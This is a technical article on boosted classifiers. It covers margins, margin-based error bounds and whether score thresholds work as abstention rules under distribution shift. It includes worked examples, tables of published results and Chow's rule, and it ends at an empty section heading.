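# Margins and Confidence of Boosted Classifiers as Signals for Abstaining under Distribution Shift

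## Boosted scores, margins and the option to abstain

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many inaccurate classifiers into one accurate classifier. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. For example, a bank could enter an applicant's income, debts and years in employment and get back the label "default" or "repay". Boosting derives such a rule from training data, which in this example are past cases whose outcomes the bank knows. Practitioners use boosting most often on tabular data like the bank's, with one row per case and one column per fact.

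A boosted classifier adds up the weighted votes of its component classifiers, so it produces a number as well as a label. Users often treat the magnitude of that number as confidence, which suggests accepting the label when the magnitude is large and referring the case to a person when it is small. Whether this policy works depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse without some definitions.

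### How boosting builds a score

The parts of a boosted classifier are simple rules called weak learners, though some authors reserve that name for the procedure that finds the rules. Teaching slides from the University of Victoria give the example of a rule that predicts spam whenever the word "bitcoin" appears in an email. A weak learner only has to beat chance, so a rule that is wrong 49% of the time is good enough. In practice, a weak learner is usually a small decision tree, which uses a few yes-or-no questions to sort inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same output.

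*A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) describes AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, for two labels, +1 and −1. Every training example starts with the same weight. In each round, the algorithm fits a weak learner to the weighted examples and measures its error ε, the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. It then gives the weak learner a voting weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is zero when the learner performs at chance and grows as the error falls. It multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and that of each correctly classified example by e^(−α), then rescales the weights to sum to one.

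Suppose there are ten examples and the first weak learner gets three wrong. Its error is 0.3 and its voting weight is about 0.42. The update raises the weight of each misclassified example from 0.10 to about 0.17 and lowers the weight of each of the other seven to about 0.07. The three misclassified examples now carry exactly half the total weight, so the first rule does no better than chance on the new weights, and the next weak learner has to find a different rule.

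Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions*, extended boosting to weak learners that output any real number, with the sign as the label and the magnitude as the confidence. For a decision tree, they showed that the best output of each leaf is ½ ln(W₊/W₋), where W₊ and W₋ are the total weights of the positive and negative training examples in that leaf. A leaf with W₊ = 0.09 and W₋ = 0.01 outputs about 1.1, and an evenly split leaf outputs 0. Each tree's prediction therefore has a confidence before any voting, and that confidence comes entirely from the weighted mix of training labels in the leaf.

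The boosting libraries in common use today, chiefly XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, use a different procedure called gradient boosting. Both AdaBoost and gradient boosting reduce a loss step by step. Schapire and Singer show that AdaBoost greedily minimises the sum, over the training examples, of e raised to minus the example's label times its current total. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as coordinate descent, which adjusts the coefficient of one weak learner at a time. Gradient boosting allows other losses. In each round it computes, for every training example, how the loss would change if that example's total changed slightly. It then fits a tree to those values and adds the tree, scaled down by a fixed factor called the learning rate.

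With the usual loss for two labels, each example's target for the next tree is its outcome (1 or 0) minus the current predicted probability. If the model gives two borrowers a 90% chance of default, and one defaults while the other repays, their targets are 0.1 and −0.9. Hard cases therefore still dominate, but through large targets instead of large weights. The three libraries differ mostly in how they build the trees. XGBoost also uses the second derivative of the loss and penalises large leaf values. LightGBM groups the values in numerical columns into bins and by default splits whichever leaf lowers the loss most. CatBoost encodes categories such as occupation using the outcomes of examples that come earlier in a random order, so an example's own outcome does not affect its encoding.

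For abstention, gradient boosting and AdaBoost differ mainly in the scale of their totals. With the usual loss, gradient boosting's total is a log-odds, so a total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and a total of 2 to about 88%. AdaBoost's total is a weighted vote with no corresponding probability.

### Score, margin and confidence

The score of an input x is the weighted sum of the weak learners' outputs, F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x), where h_t is the weak learner from round t and α_t is its voting weight. The sign of the score is the predicted label. Dividing the score by the total weight α₁ + … + α_T gives the normalised score f(x), which lies between −1 and 1 if every weak learner's output does. The outputs of trees in gradient boosting can fall outside this range, but one can divide each tree's output by its largest absolute leaf value and multiply its weight by the same value.

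The margin of an example is y f(x), the true label times the normalised score. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Confidence is the absolute value of the score, |F(x)|, or |f(x)| on the normalised scale.

Suppose five weak learners have weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which sum to one. On input A the first four vote plus and the last votes minus, so f(A) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8. On input B the first two vote plus and the other three vote minus, so f(B) = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The predicted label is plus for both inputs, although an unweighted majority vote would give minus on B. A system that answers only when confidence exceeds 0.5 answers A and abstains on B. If the true labels are plus for A and minus for B, the margins are 0.8 and −0.1, so the system answered A correctly and avoided an error by abstaining on B.

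If the true label of A is instead minus, its margin is −0.8, but its confidence is still 0.8 and the system still answers. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction above the threshold for answering, and its score does not distinguish it from a confident success. Computing a margin requires the true label, which is known for training and test examples but not for a new input, so the system has only the confidence to use when deciding whether to answer.

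The literature does not always distinguish margin from confidence. Freund and Schapire write that the magnitude of the margin can serve as a measure of confidence in the prediction. This is correct, because the magnitude of the margin equals the confidence. But the margin's sign depends on the label, and someone deciding whether to abstain would like to know the sign because it shows whether the prediction is correct. More recently, *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026), which studies another family of additive classifiers, calls the score margin a direct measure of prediction confidence and recommends it as a guide for abstaining.

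Normalising divides all of a model's scores by the same positive number, so it does not change how that model ranks inputs. A threshold of 0.5 on the normalised score accepts the same inputs as a threshold of half the total weight on the raw score. Normalising does affect comparisons between models. Suppose one model has a total weight of 5 and gives an input a score of 2, while another, trained for many more rounds, has a total weight of 50 and gives the same input a score of 10. The second model looks five times as confident by raw score, but its normalised score is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the first.

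The same problem arises wherever scales differ. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes five models, each with its own rescaling of confidence, and warns that pooling their predictions into one ranking can give a result appreciably different from the average of the five rankings. Even scores that share a range from −1 to 1 can mean different things. *Boosting the margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1997) compared boosting with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote. With full-sized decision trees, bagging gave as many as half of the training examples a margin of 1, while boosting gave none of them a margin near 1 but made fewer errors on new data. A normalised score of 0.7 may therefore be ordinary for one method and close to the maximum for another.

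### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Prediction with the option to abstain is called selective prediction. Its oldest form is abstaining when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces this method to work by Chow in 1957 and cites an argument that it is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one for its distribution.

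A selective system's performance is described by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both over a single distribution of inputs and labels. If g(x) is 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains, coverage is the mean of g, and selective risk is the mean of the error times g, divided by the coverage. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

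The table lists ten invented predictions in order of confidence. In each row, the last two columns give coverage and selective risk for a system that answers that row and every row above it.

| Normalised score | True label | Margin | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.92 | + | 0.92 | 10% | 0% |
| −0.85 | − | 0.85 | 20% | 0% |
| +0.80 | + | 0.80 | 30% | 0% |
| +0.71 | − | −0.71 | 40% | 25% |
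| −0.62 | − | 0.62 | 50% | 20% |
| +0.55 | + | 0.55 | 60% | 17% |
| −0.41 | + | −0.41 | 70% | 29% |
| +0.30 | + | 0.30 | 80% | 25% |
| −0.18 | + | −0.18 | 90% | 33% |
| +0.10 | − | −0.10 | 100% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers six of the ten cases and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 17%, compared with 40% if it answered all ten. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts coverage to 40% but increases the risk to 25%, because the system drops two correct answers and keeps the confident error in the fourth row. Jumps this large come partly from the tiny sample. With N test cases, coverage can only change in steps of 1/N (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026).

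The risk-coverage curve can be compared with two reference curves. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that if the system abstained at random, the expected risk would equal the overall error rate at every coverage, which here is a flat line at 40%. A perfect ordering would put all six correct predictions first, so the risk would be zero up to 60% coverage and then rise to 40% at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between this ideal curve and the actual one the selective classification gap.

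Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it. Averaging the ten risks in the table gives an area of about 19%, compared with 11% for the perfect ordering and 40% for random abstention. Publications calculate the area slightly differently, so their values are not always comparable. The Pap smear work, for example, divides by the width of its coverage grid, which gives somewhat larger values. Another common summary is the largest coverage that keeps risk within a stated limit. Here, a risk limit of 20% allows 60% coverage.

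### Calibration and ranking

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the predictions by confidence, whereas calibration depends on the confidence values themselves. Rabanser and Papernot use the standard definition, under which a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every t, a fraction t of the predictions it assigns probability t are correct.

A model can be well calibrated without ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, or the reverse. If a model assigned a probability of 60% to each of the ten predictions above, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, since six are correct, but the probabilities would be useless for deciding where to abstain. If it instead assigned 99% to the six correct predictions and 98% to the four wrong ones, it would be badly calibrated but would rank every correct prediction above every wrong one.

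Calibrating a model after training therefore often does nothing for abstention. Rabanser and Papernot show that any correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the same inputs accepted at a given coverage, and so the same errors. For boosted classifiers with two labels, the usual correction fits a curve to the signed score, which can change the order. If the curve places even odds at F = 0.3 instead of 0, an input with a score of 0.4 becomes less certain than one with a score of −0.1, and an input with a score of 0.2 changes its label. These changes come from moving the dividing line and add no new information about individual inputs.

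Calibration errors damage ranking when they affect some kinds of input more than others. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a neural network that answers questions about a text, using an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar material. The network was overconfident on the unfamiliar half relative to the familiar half, so wrong answers on unfamiliar material ranked above right answers on familiar material. With a threshold on its probabilities, the network could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy; a perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised that to 75%.

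### How new inputs can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data a system receives in use. Its effect on a confidence threshold depends a good deal on what has changed. A bank's model for loan defaults can illustrate the main cases.

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, suppose the bank runs a campaign at universities and applicants under 25 become three times as frequent, but an applicant with the same characteristics is as likely to default as before. The density ratio is an input's frequency in the test distribution divided by its frequency in the training distribution, so it is three for these applicants.

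Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, if interest rates rise, applicants with the same income, debts and employment history as last year's might default twice as often. The inputs would look the same as before, and so would the scores, because a score is a fixed function of the inputs.

A foreign input comes from a region that the training data do not cover. For example, a bank might train its classifier on applicants with annual incomes between 10,000 and 150,000, then receive an application from someone who earns two million. Many authors call such inputs out-of-distribution, though some use that term for any shifted data. A foreign input can be seen as the limit of covariate shift, where the density ratio is infinite and the training data provide no evidence about the label.

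Real shifts seldom fit one description. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten data sets with naturally occurring shifts and sorted them by whether the test data come from new domains, such as a hospital or a wildlife camera absent from training, or from known domains in new proportions. They note that some cases are hybrids. Even a change in proportions may not be pure covariate shift. If two regions have different default rates for applicants with the same recorded inputs, and region is not recorded, then a change in the regional mix changes the relation between those inputs and the label.

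### Three claims behind the use of confidence

The oldest claim is that a boosted classifier with large margins on most of its training examples will have low average error on new data. Schapire and colleagues proved an upper bound of this form on the error rate when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Abstention requires that, among new inputs, those with large scores are more likely to be classified correctly than those with small scores. A low average error does not guarantee this. For example, two classifiers could each err on 40 of 1,000 inputs, an average error of 4%. If all 40 of the first classifier's errors have a confidence below 0.1, a low threshold removes them all. If all 40 of the second classifier's errors have a confidence above 0.9, each increase in the threshold up to that level discards only correct answers and raises the selective risk.

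Transfer is the claim that either property carries over to a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. The definitions of coverage and selective risk don't support this claim, since both are averages over a particular distribution and can change while the classifier and the threshold stay fixed. Rabanser and Papernot found that the selective classification gap widened as shifts grew more severe, both in an artificial two-dimensional problem and in photographs with added corruption. They also found a wider gap in tissue images from a hospital outside the training set. Their models for the photographs and tissue images were neural networks, which can behave quite differently from boosted trees away from the training data.

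## What margin theorems prove about error

The claim that large training margins imply low average error grew out of a puzzling result in letter recognition. Schapire and colleagues ran AdaBoost with full-sized decision trees on a data set of 26 letters. After five rounds, the combined classifier made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. More trees could not lower the training error, and they made the classifier far more complicated, with more than two million tree nodes after 1,000 rounds. Yet by then its test error had fallen to 3.1%. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%, and a bagged vote of 1,000 trees had 6.6%.

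The theory of the time predicted the opposite. Reyzin and Schapire recount in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006) that an early bound put the test error at no more than the training error plus a term of order √(Td/m). Here T is the number of rounds, m is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension of the weak learners (the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way). This term grows by a factor of about 14 between round 5 and round 1,000.

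Training error depends only on the signs of the margins, but Schapire and colleagues found that the sizes of the margins were still changing. With 26 labels, the margin is the weight of the votes for the right letter minus the weight of the votes for the most popular wrong one. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from about 7.7% at round 5 to zero by round 100. They proposed that the growth in margins explained the fall in test error, and proved a theorem to support this.

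### The theorem and its proof

Let H be the set of available weak learners, and suppose for now that it is finite, with |H| members. The m training examples are independent draws from a distribution D. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every weighted vote f satisfies, for every θ above zero:

error of f on D ≤ (share of training margins at or below θ) + O(√((ln m · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / m))

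The O hides a constant factor, and the number of rounds does not appear in the bound. A larger θ shrinks the square root but usually raises the share of training margins below θ. The inequality holds for all votes at once, so it holds for whichever vote an algorithm picks after looking at the data. It therefore covers bagging as well as boosting.

The proof replaces the weighted vote f with a small random sample of weak learners. The voting weights sum to one, so we can treat them as probabilities and draw N weak learners with those probabilities, allowing repeats. Let g(x) be the plain average of their outputs on x. The expected value of g(x) is f(x).

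Suppose f is wrong on some example, so that its margin is zero or less. Then either the committee's margin is at most θ/2, or it exceeds f's margin by more than θ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its expectation, shows that the second case has probability at most e^(−Nθ²/8). The error of f is therefore at most the probability that a committee has a margin of θ/2 or less on a new example, plus e^(−Nθ²/8).

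The next step connects new examples to the training set. For one committee fixed in advance, the share of training examples with a margin of θ/2 or less will be close to the corresponding probability on new data. But f depends on the training data, and the committee depends on f, so the two quantities have to be close for all possible committees simultaneously. There are at most |H|^N committees, and a committee of N members can produce only N + 1 different margins. A union bound adds up the probabilities of failure over all these cases. Schapire and colleagues show that the total stays below δ if one allows a gap of

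ε = √(ln(N(N + 1)²|H|^N / δ) / (2m)).

It remains to get back from the committee to the vote, this time on the training set. If a training example has a margin above θ under f, the committee's margin drops to θ/2 or below with probability at most e^(−Nθ²/8), again by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding the pieces gives

error of f ≤ (share of training margins at or below θ) + 2e^(−Nθ²/8) + ε.

A larger committee approximates the vote more closely, but the union bound must then cover more possible committees. Setting N to about (4/θ²) ln(m / ln|H|) balances these two effects and yields the theorem. The number of boosting rounds does not appear in the bound because the committee's size depends on the margin and not on the number of trees in the vote, so a vote of 1,000 trees with large margins behaves almost like a much smaller vote.

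### How large the extra term is

Suppose a data set has 16,000 training examples and 16 columns, each with 16 possible values, and the weak learners are stumps (decision trees with a single split). Each column has 15 possible cut points, with two possible labellings each, so there are 16 × 15 × 2 = 480 stumps. At θ = 0.5, ignoring δ and the hidden constant, the extra term is √(9.68 × 6.17 / (0.25 × 16,000)), or about 0.12.

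The constants in the proof make the bound larger. With δ at 5%, the committee has 126 members, the two exponential terms total 0.04, and ε is 0.16. So even if every training margin exceeded 0.5, the theorem would guarantee only an error rate below about 20%. Stumps seldom produce margins that large. At θ = 0.1, the calculation without constants gives 0.61.

The bound is worse for full-sized trees. The trees in the letter experiment had around 2,000 nodes each, about half of which were splits. If each of 1,000 splits can be any of 240 possibilities, ln|H| is roughly 5,500, and the extra term at θ = 0.5 comes to about 3.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Schapire and colleagues concede that their bounds are too loose for quantitative predictions and claim only that they explain the shape of the learning curves. The experiment that made the theory famous therefore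 supports it only through a correlation between growing margins and falling error.

A companion theorem concerns the training set alone and explains why AdaBoost enlarges margins in the first place. Suppose every weak learner has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ. Schapire and colleagues prove that after T rounds the share of training margins at or below θ is at most

(√((1 − 2γ)^(1−θ) · (1 + 2γ)^(1+θ)))^T.

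When θ is smaller than γ, the quantity in the outer brackets is below 1 and the share shrinks exponentially. For example, if every weak learner has a weighted error of at most 30%, then γ = 0.2, and after 100 rounds at most about 1.1% of training examples can have a margin of 0.1 or less. On this account, boosting should fail only when there is too little training data for the complexity of the weak learners, or when their weighted errors rise too quickly towards one half.

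### Larger margins with worse error

If large margins caused low error, an algorithm that produced larger margins than AdaBoost should make fewer errors. Breiman (1999) tested this in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*. He proved a bound based on the minimum margin, the smallest margin of any training example. When all margins exceed θ, the extra term in his bound shrinks roughly like ln m / m, while the extra term in the bound above shrinks like the square root of ln m / m. He then compared AdaBoost with arc-gv, an algorithm that pushes the minimum margin towards the largest achievable value.

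Arc-gv differs from AdaBoost only in the voting weights. It takes AdaBoost's weight and subtracts ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the minimum margin of the vote so far. A weak learner with a weighted error of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.42 from AdaBoost but only 0.22 from arc-gv once the minimum margin has reached 0.2. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost, and not only at the minimum, but it made more errors on test data in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

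Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison with the same kind of weak learner, trees pruned to 16 leaves. They ran both algorithms for 500 rounds because they saw no clear difference in margins at Breiman's 100 rounds. The table gives their averages over ten random splits of each data set. Tree depth is the number of questions on the longest path through a tree.

| Data set | Minimum margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
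|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46% / 3.04% | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46% / 7.69% | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18% / 3.45% | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Breiman's result held up on all five data sets. Reyzin and Schapire's explanation is in the last column. Breiman had tried to equalise the complexity of the weak learners by fixing the number of leaves, but arc-gv used deeper trees, and there are many more ways to build a 16-leaf tree when long paths are allowed. In the theorem this means a larger |H|, which can offset a larger θ. Reyzin and Schapire also measured overfitting directly, as the gap between the test and training error of the individual trees. This gap was larger for arc-gv on every data set, for example 4.1 percentage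 points against 3.5 on breast cancer.

This explanation fits some rows better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the average depths were almost identical and the gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's. Such a small difference in depth seems unlikely to explain all of the difference in test error.

Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which all have the same depth. Arc-gv still had a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost on three of the five data sets, but its average margins were much lower, at 0.07 against AdaBoost's 0.27 on breast cancer and 0.06 against 0.21 on splice. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five, mostly by small amounts. With complexity held fixed, arc-gv no longer had better margins overall, so it was no longer a counterexample. This defends the theory against Breiman's objection, but it doesn't show that deliberately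 increasing margins lowers error.

The dispute left a mathematical loose end, because Breiman's bound was sharper than the one it challenged. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, closed it with bounds that use the k-th smallest training margin, for any k, instead of the minimum. Write p for the share of training margins below θ, and A for ln m · ln|H| / (θ²m). Up to constants, and leaving out δ, their result is

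error of f ≤ p + O(√(p·A) + A).

If p is zero, the extra term is of order A, as in Breiman's bound. If p is a sizeable fraction, the term is of order √A, as in the bound of Schapire and colleagues. A handful of examples with tiny margins, such as mislabelled ones, now adds little to the bound. In the stump example A is 0.015, so with 2% of margins below 0.5 the extra term falls from 0.12 to about 0.03, ignoring constants.

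The constants matter here too. Gao and Zhou state one version of their bound with explicit numbers. For 480 stumps, θ = 0.5, p = 0 and 16,000 examples, its extra term is about 0.32, which is larger than the 0.20 from the older proof. The better rate helps only with more data. At a million examples, Gao and Zhou's term is about 0.007 and the older one is about 0.03.

### Gradient boosting has small margins and low error

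The theory so far was built around AdaBoost, whose weak learners output +1 or −1. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) compared AdaBoost with LightGBM in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, using 200 rounds of boosting and the same number of leaves for both. They rescaled LightGBM's trees so that their outputs also lay between −1 and 1.

| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost / LightGBM | Mean training margin, AdaBoost / LightGBM |
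|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 3.31% / 2.91% | 0.170 / 0.028 |
| Boone | 5.89% / 5.52% | 0.311 / 0.082 |
| Higgs | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.075 / 0.018 |
| Diabetes | 26.8% / 26.0% | 0.148 / 0.142 |

LightGBM was slightly more accurate than AdaBoost on every data set, although its mean margins on the three larger ones were only about a sixth to a quarter of AdaBoost's. Reyzin and Schapire's reply to Breiman, which appeals to tree complexity, does not explain this result, because LightGBM's trees were as deep as AdaBoost's or slightly deeper.

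The margins are small because, once gradient boosting has fitted most examples well, each new tree outputs large values for the few that are not and values close to zero for the rest. On Forest Cover, only about one in 5,000 of the trees' scaled predictions was larger than 0.95 in absolute value. Suppose 100 trees have equal weight, and the first outputs 1 on an example whose label is +1 while the other 99 output 0. Normalising divides by the total weight, so the margin falls from 1 to 0.01, even though the later trees gave no reason to doubt the label.

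Grønlund and colleagues proved a refined bound that takes this into account. In the earlier bounds, the penalty for a small margin is θ⁻². The refined bound multiplies θ⁻² by a factor that measures how far individual weak learners' outputs lie from the full vote, based on the average of (f(x) − h(x))² over weak learners h drawn by voting weight. The penalty is this product or θ⁻¹, whichever is larger. The committee argument allows a smaller penalty when nearly all members of a random committee output values near zero, because the committee then tracks the full vote much more closely. In the extreme case where exactly one weak learner decides each training example and all others output 0, the penalty falls from θ⁻² to θ⁻¹, or from 10,000 to 100 at θ = 0.01.

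On Forest Cover the factor was 0.969 for AdaBoost and 0.025 for LightGBM. For a rough comparison, set at each classifier's mean margin θ, the old penalties are about 35 for AdaBoost and 1,280 for LightGBM, while the refined ones are about 34 and 36. Grønlund and colleagues compare the two classifiers across the whole range of margins and find that the refined penalty slightly favours LightGBM, in line with the test errors. They note that this does not prove that small predictions are the real or only explanation. They also designed the bound after seeing the pattern it had to explain, and their experiments cover four data sets.

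The study gives another reason not to reuse one model's abstention threshold for a different model. Normalised scores from gradient boosting can be tiny for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the label, so a rule such as "answer when |f(x)| exceeds 0.5" could reject nearly all inputs to a LightGBM model while accepting many inputs to a less accurate AdaBoost model.

### What the bounds of 2025 and 2026 settle

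The remaining theoretical work concerns the exact size of the extra term. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, proved an upper bound that matches a known lower bound up to a constant. Their bound differs from Gao and Zhou's mainly by replacing the ln m under the square root with ln(e/p), where p is again the share of training examples with small margins. With m = 16,000 and p = 2%, this lowers the logarithm from 9.7 to 4.9 and shrinks that part of the bound by about 30%. The improvement comes from keeping two negative quantities that Schapire and colleagues had dropped from their proof.

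Grønlund and colleagues proved the lower bound. For almost any combination of margin, sample size and number of weak learners, there is a distribution and a set of weak learners for which a vote with those margins has an error about as large as the upper bound. The upper bound is therefore tight, meaning that no guarantee based on these quantities alone can improve on it, except in the constant and at some extreme sample sizes. The error on a particular data set can still be far smaller, as it was for the letters.

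Trees that split on continuous columns form an infinite set, so the VC dimension d replaces ln|H|. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) proves a nearly tight bound for this case. It also shows that a majority vote over three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on its own independent sample, has an expected error of order d/(γ²m), where γ is the weak learners' guaranteed advantage over chance. No boosting method can do better than this order in the worst case, and AdaBoost alone has a larger error by a logarithmic factor.

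Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, removed the last gap for AdaBoost. Over a wide range of sample sizes its worst-case error is of order

d · ln(mγ²/d) / (mγ²) + ln(1/δ)/m.

The proof first shows that AdaBoost gives every training example a margin above γ/2 after ln(m)/γ² rounds, which is about 970 rounds for 16,000 examples and γ = 0.1. It then bounds the error of any vote with such margins. (Høgsgaard credits the language model ChatGPT 5.5 with a significant contribution to the proof idea.)

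This result assumes a weak learner that beats chance by γ on every reweighting of the training examples, and many real data sets make that impossible. If two loan applicants have identical records and one defaults while the other repays, a reweighting can put half the weight on each, and then every classifier has a weighted error of exactly one half. The Higgs data probably violate the condition as well, since AdaBoost still misclassified 17.8% of the training examples after 200 rounds with large trees. The bound also assumes weak learners that output +1 or −1, so it does not apply to LightGBM or XGBoost as people normally use them.

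### From average error to confident errors

All of these bounds concern the error rate over all inputs, but a system that abstains needs a bound on errors among the inputs it answers. The committee proof, with one change, gives such a bound, which is derived below rather than taken from the literature.

Let the system answer when |f(x)| exceeds a threshold τ. A confident error is then an example with a margin below −τ. In the original proof, the committee's cut-off of θ/2 lies halfway between 0, where errors begin, and θ. For confident errors, move it to (θ − τ)/2, halfway between −τ and θ. A committee now has to stray from the vote by (θ + τ)/2 to cause trouble in either direction, so each exponential term becomes e^(−N(θ+τ)²/8). The union bound goes through as before, and the result is

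probability of a confident error ≤ (share of training margins at or below θ) + O(√((ln m · ln|H| / (θ + τ)² + ln(1/δ)) / m)).

The gap has grown from θ to θ + τ, so the guarantee is stronger than the one for ordinary errors. With 480 stumps, 16,000 examples and both θ and τ at 0.5, the extra term falls from 0.12 to 0.06 without constants, and from 0.20 to 0.12 with them. θ can be zero or negative, as long as it stays above −τ. At θ = 0, the first term is the training error.

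Dividing the right-hand side by the coverage gives a bound on selective risk, but most of the gain disappears. Suppose 2% of the training margins are at or below 0.5 and the system answers 60% of inputs. The bound on confident errors is 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14, so the bound on selective risk is 0.14/0.6, or about 23%. The original theorem bounds the error rate at about 22% for a system that answers everything. If τ rises to 0.8 and coverage drops to 20%, the bound on confident errors falls to 12%, but the bound on selective risk rises to 60%, even though the actual risk may well have fallen.

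The bound is loose partly because its argument covers the worst case over all committees, and partly because it counts examples with small margins. A training example with a margin of 0.1 adds to the first term at θ = 0.5, although a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have abstained on it. Lowering θ removes such examples from the count but narrows the gap between θ and zero.

Labelled examples not used in training give a much better limit on the rate of confident errors. With 4,000 such examples and a threshold fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate at most 0.02 above the observed rate, with 95% probability. This calculation uses neither the training margins nor the number of weak learners. A practitioner who can spare the examples has no reason to rely on the margin bound for this purpose.

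The derivation also does not show that predictions with large scores are likely to be right. The probability of a confident error falls as τ rises for any classifier, because a higher threshold can only remove cases. For abstention to help, confident errors must fall faster than coverage, and the bound does not establish that they do.

It also gives no error probability for an individual input. The δ refers to the draw of the training set, and the other probabilities are averages over all inputs. A 14% limit on confident errors could hold even if 1% of inputs received a score of 0.9 and every one of those predictions was wrong. How often predictions with a given score are correct is a question of calibration, and answering it requires labelled examples at that score.

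### The step that needs the training distribution

The two uses of Hoeffding's inequality that compare the committee with the vote hold for each input separately, wherever it came from, because the randomness is in the choice of committee members. The union bound step relies on the assumption that training and new data come from the same distribution. It uses the share of training examples on which a committee has a small margin to estimate the corresponding probability on new data. If the new examples come from a different distribution, that estimate has no basis, and the bound no longer limits the error.

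Suppose a bank's loan classifier predicts repayment with a confidence of 0.9 for a group of applicants who all default, and classifies everyone else correctly with margins above 0.5. If the group makes up 0.1% of applicants, the error rate is 0.1%. If the bank opens a branch where the group makes up half of the applicants, the error rate there is 50%, and every error is a confident one. The bound on confident errors stays the same because the training margins have not changed. This is pure covariate shift, since the label for any given applicant is also unchanged. If the bank knew how much more common the group had become, it could reweight the training margins accordingly.

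The same step requires independent examples, and examples can be dependent even without any shift. If the bank's 16,000 training cases are 16 monthly records for each of 1,000 borrowers, the effective sample size is closer to 1,000 than to 16,000. In the stump example, replacing 16,000 with 1,000 raises the extra term at θ = 0.5 from 0.12 to about 0.41, ignoring constant factors.

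## When thresholding the score is the right abstention rule

Under strong assumptions, the best abstention rule is to abstain when the size of the boosted score falls below a threshold. This result comes from theory that assigns a loss to each error and each abstention, then finds the rule with the lowest expected loss. The margin bounds, by contrast, do not show that a classifier is right more often on inputs with large scores.

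### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. For the bank, c might be the cost of a manual review divided by the average loss from a wrong decision. Let q(x) be the probability that an input x has the label plus. Answering plus has an expected loss of 1 − q(x), and answering minus has an expected loss of q(x). The policy with the lowest expected loss gives the likelier label when its probability is above 1 − c and abstains when it is below. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining never lowers the expected loss, because a random guess has an expected loss of 0.5.

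This policy is called Chow's rule. Chow (1957) studied it for machines that read characters, and also considered a version without costs, in which the designer fixes the share of abstentions and wants as few errors as possible. The solution is again a threshold. If a system answered an input with a 20% chance of error and abstained on an equally common input with a 10% chance, it could lower its error rate at the same coverage by abstaining on the first and answering the second. Ordering inputs by the probability of the more likely label therefore gives the lowest possible risk-coverage curve.

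*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that the optimal system's error rate can be calculated from its abstention rates alone. Suppose c rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the system answers an extra 2% of inputs. Each of those inputs has an error probability between 10% and 11%, so the overall error rate rises by about 0.21 percentage points. A bank that knew q(x) exactly could add up such steps to calculate its error rate without any labels.

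### From exponential loss to a threshold

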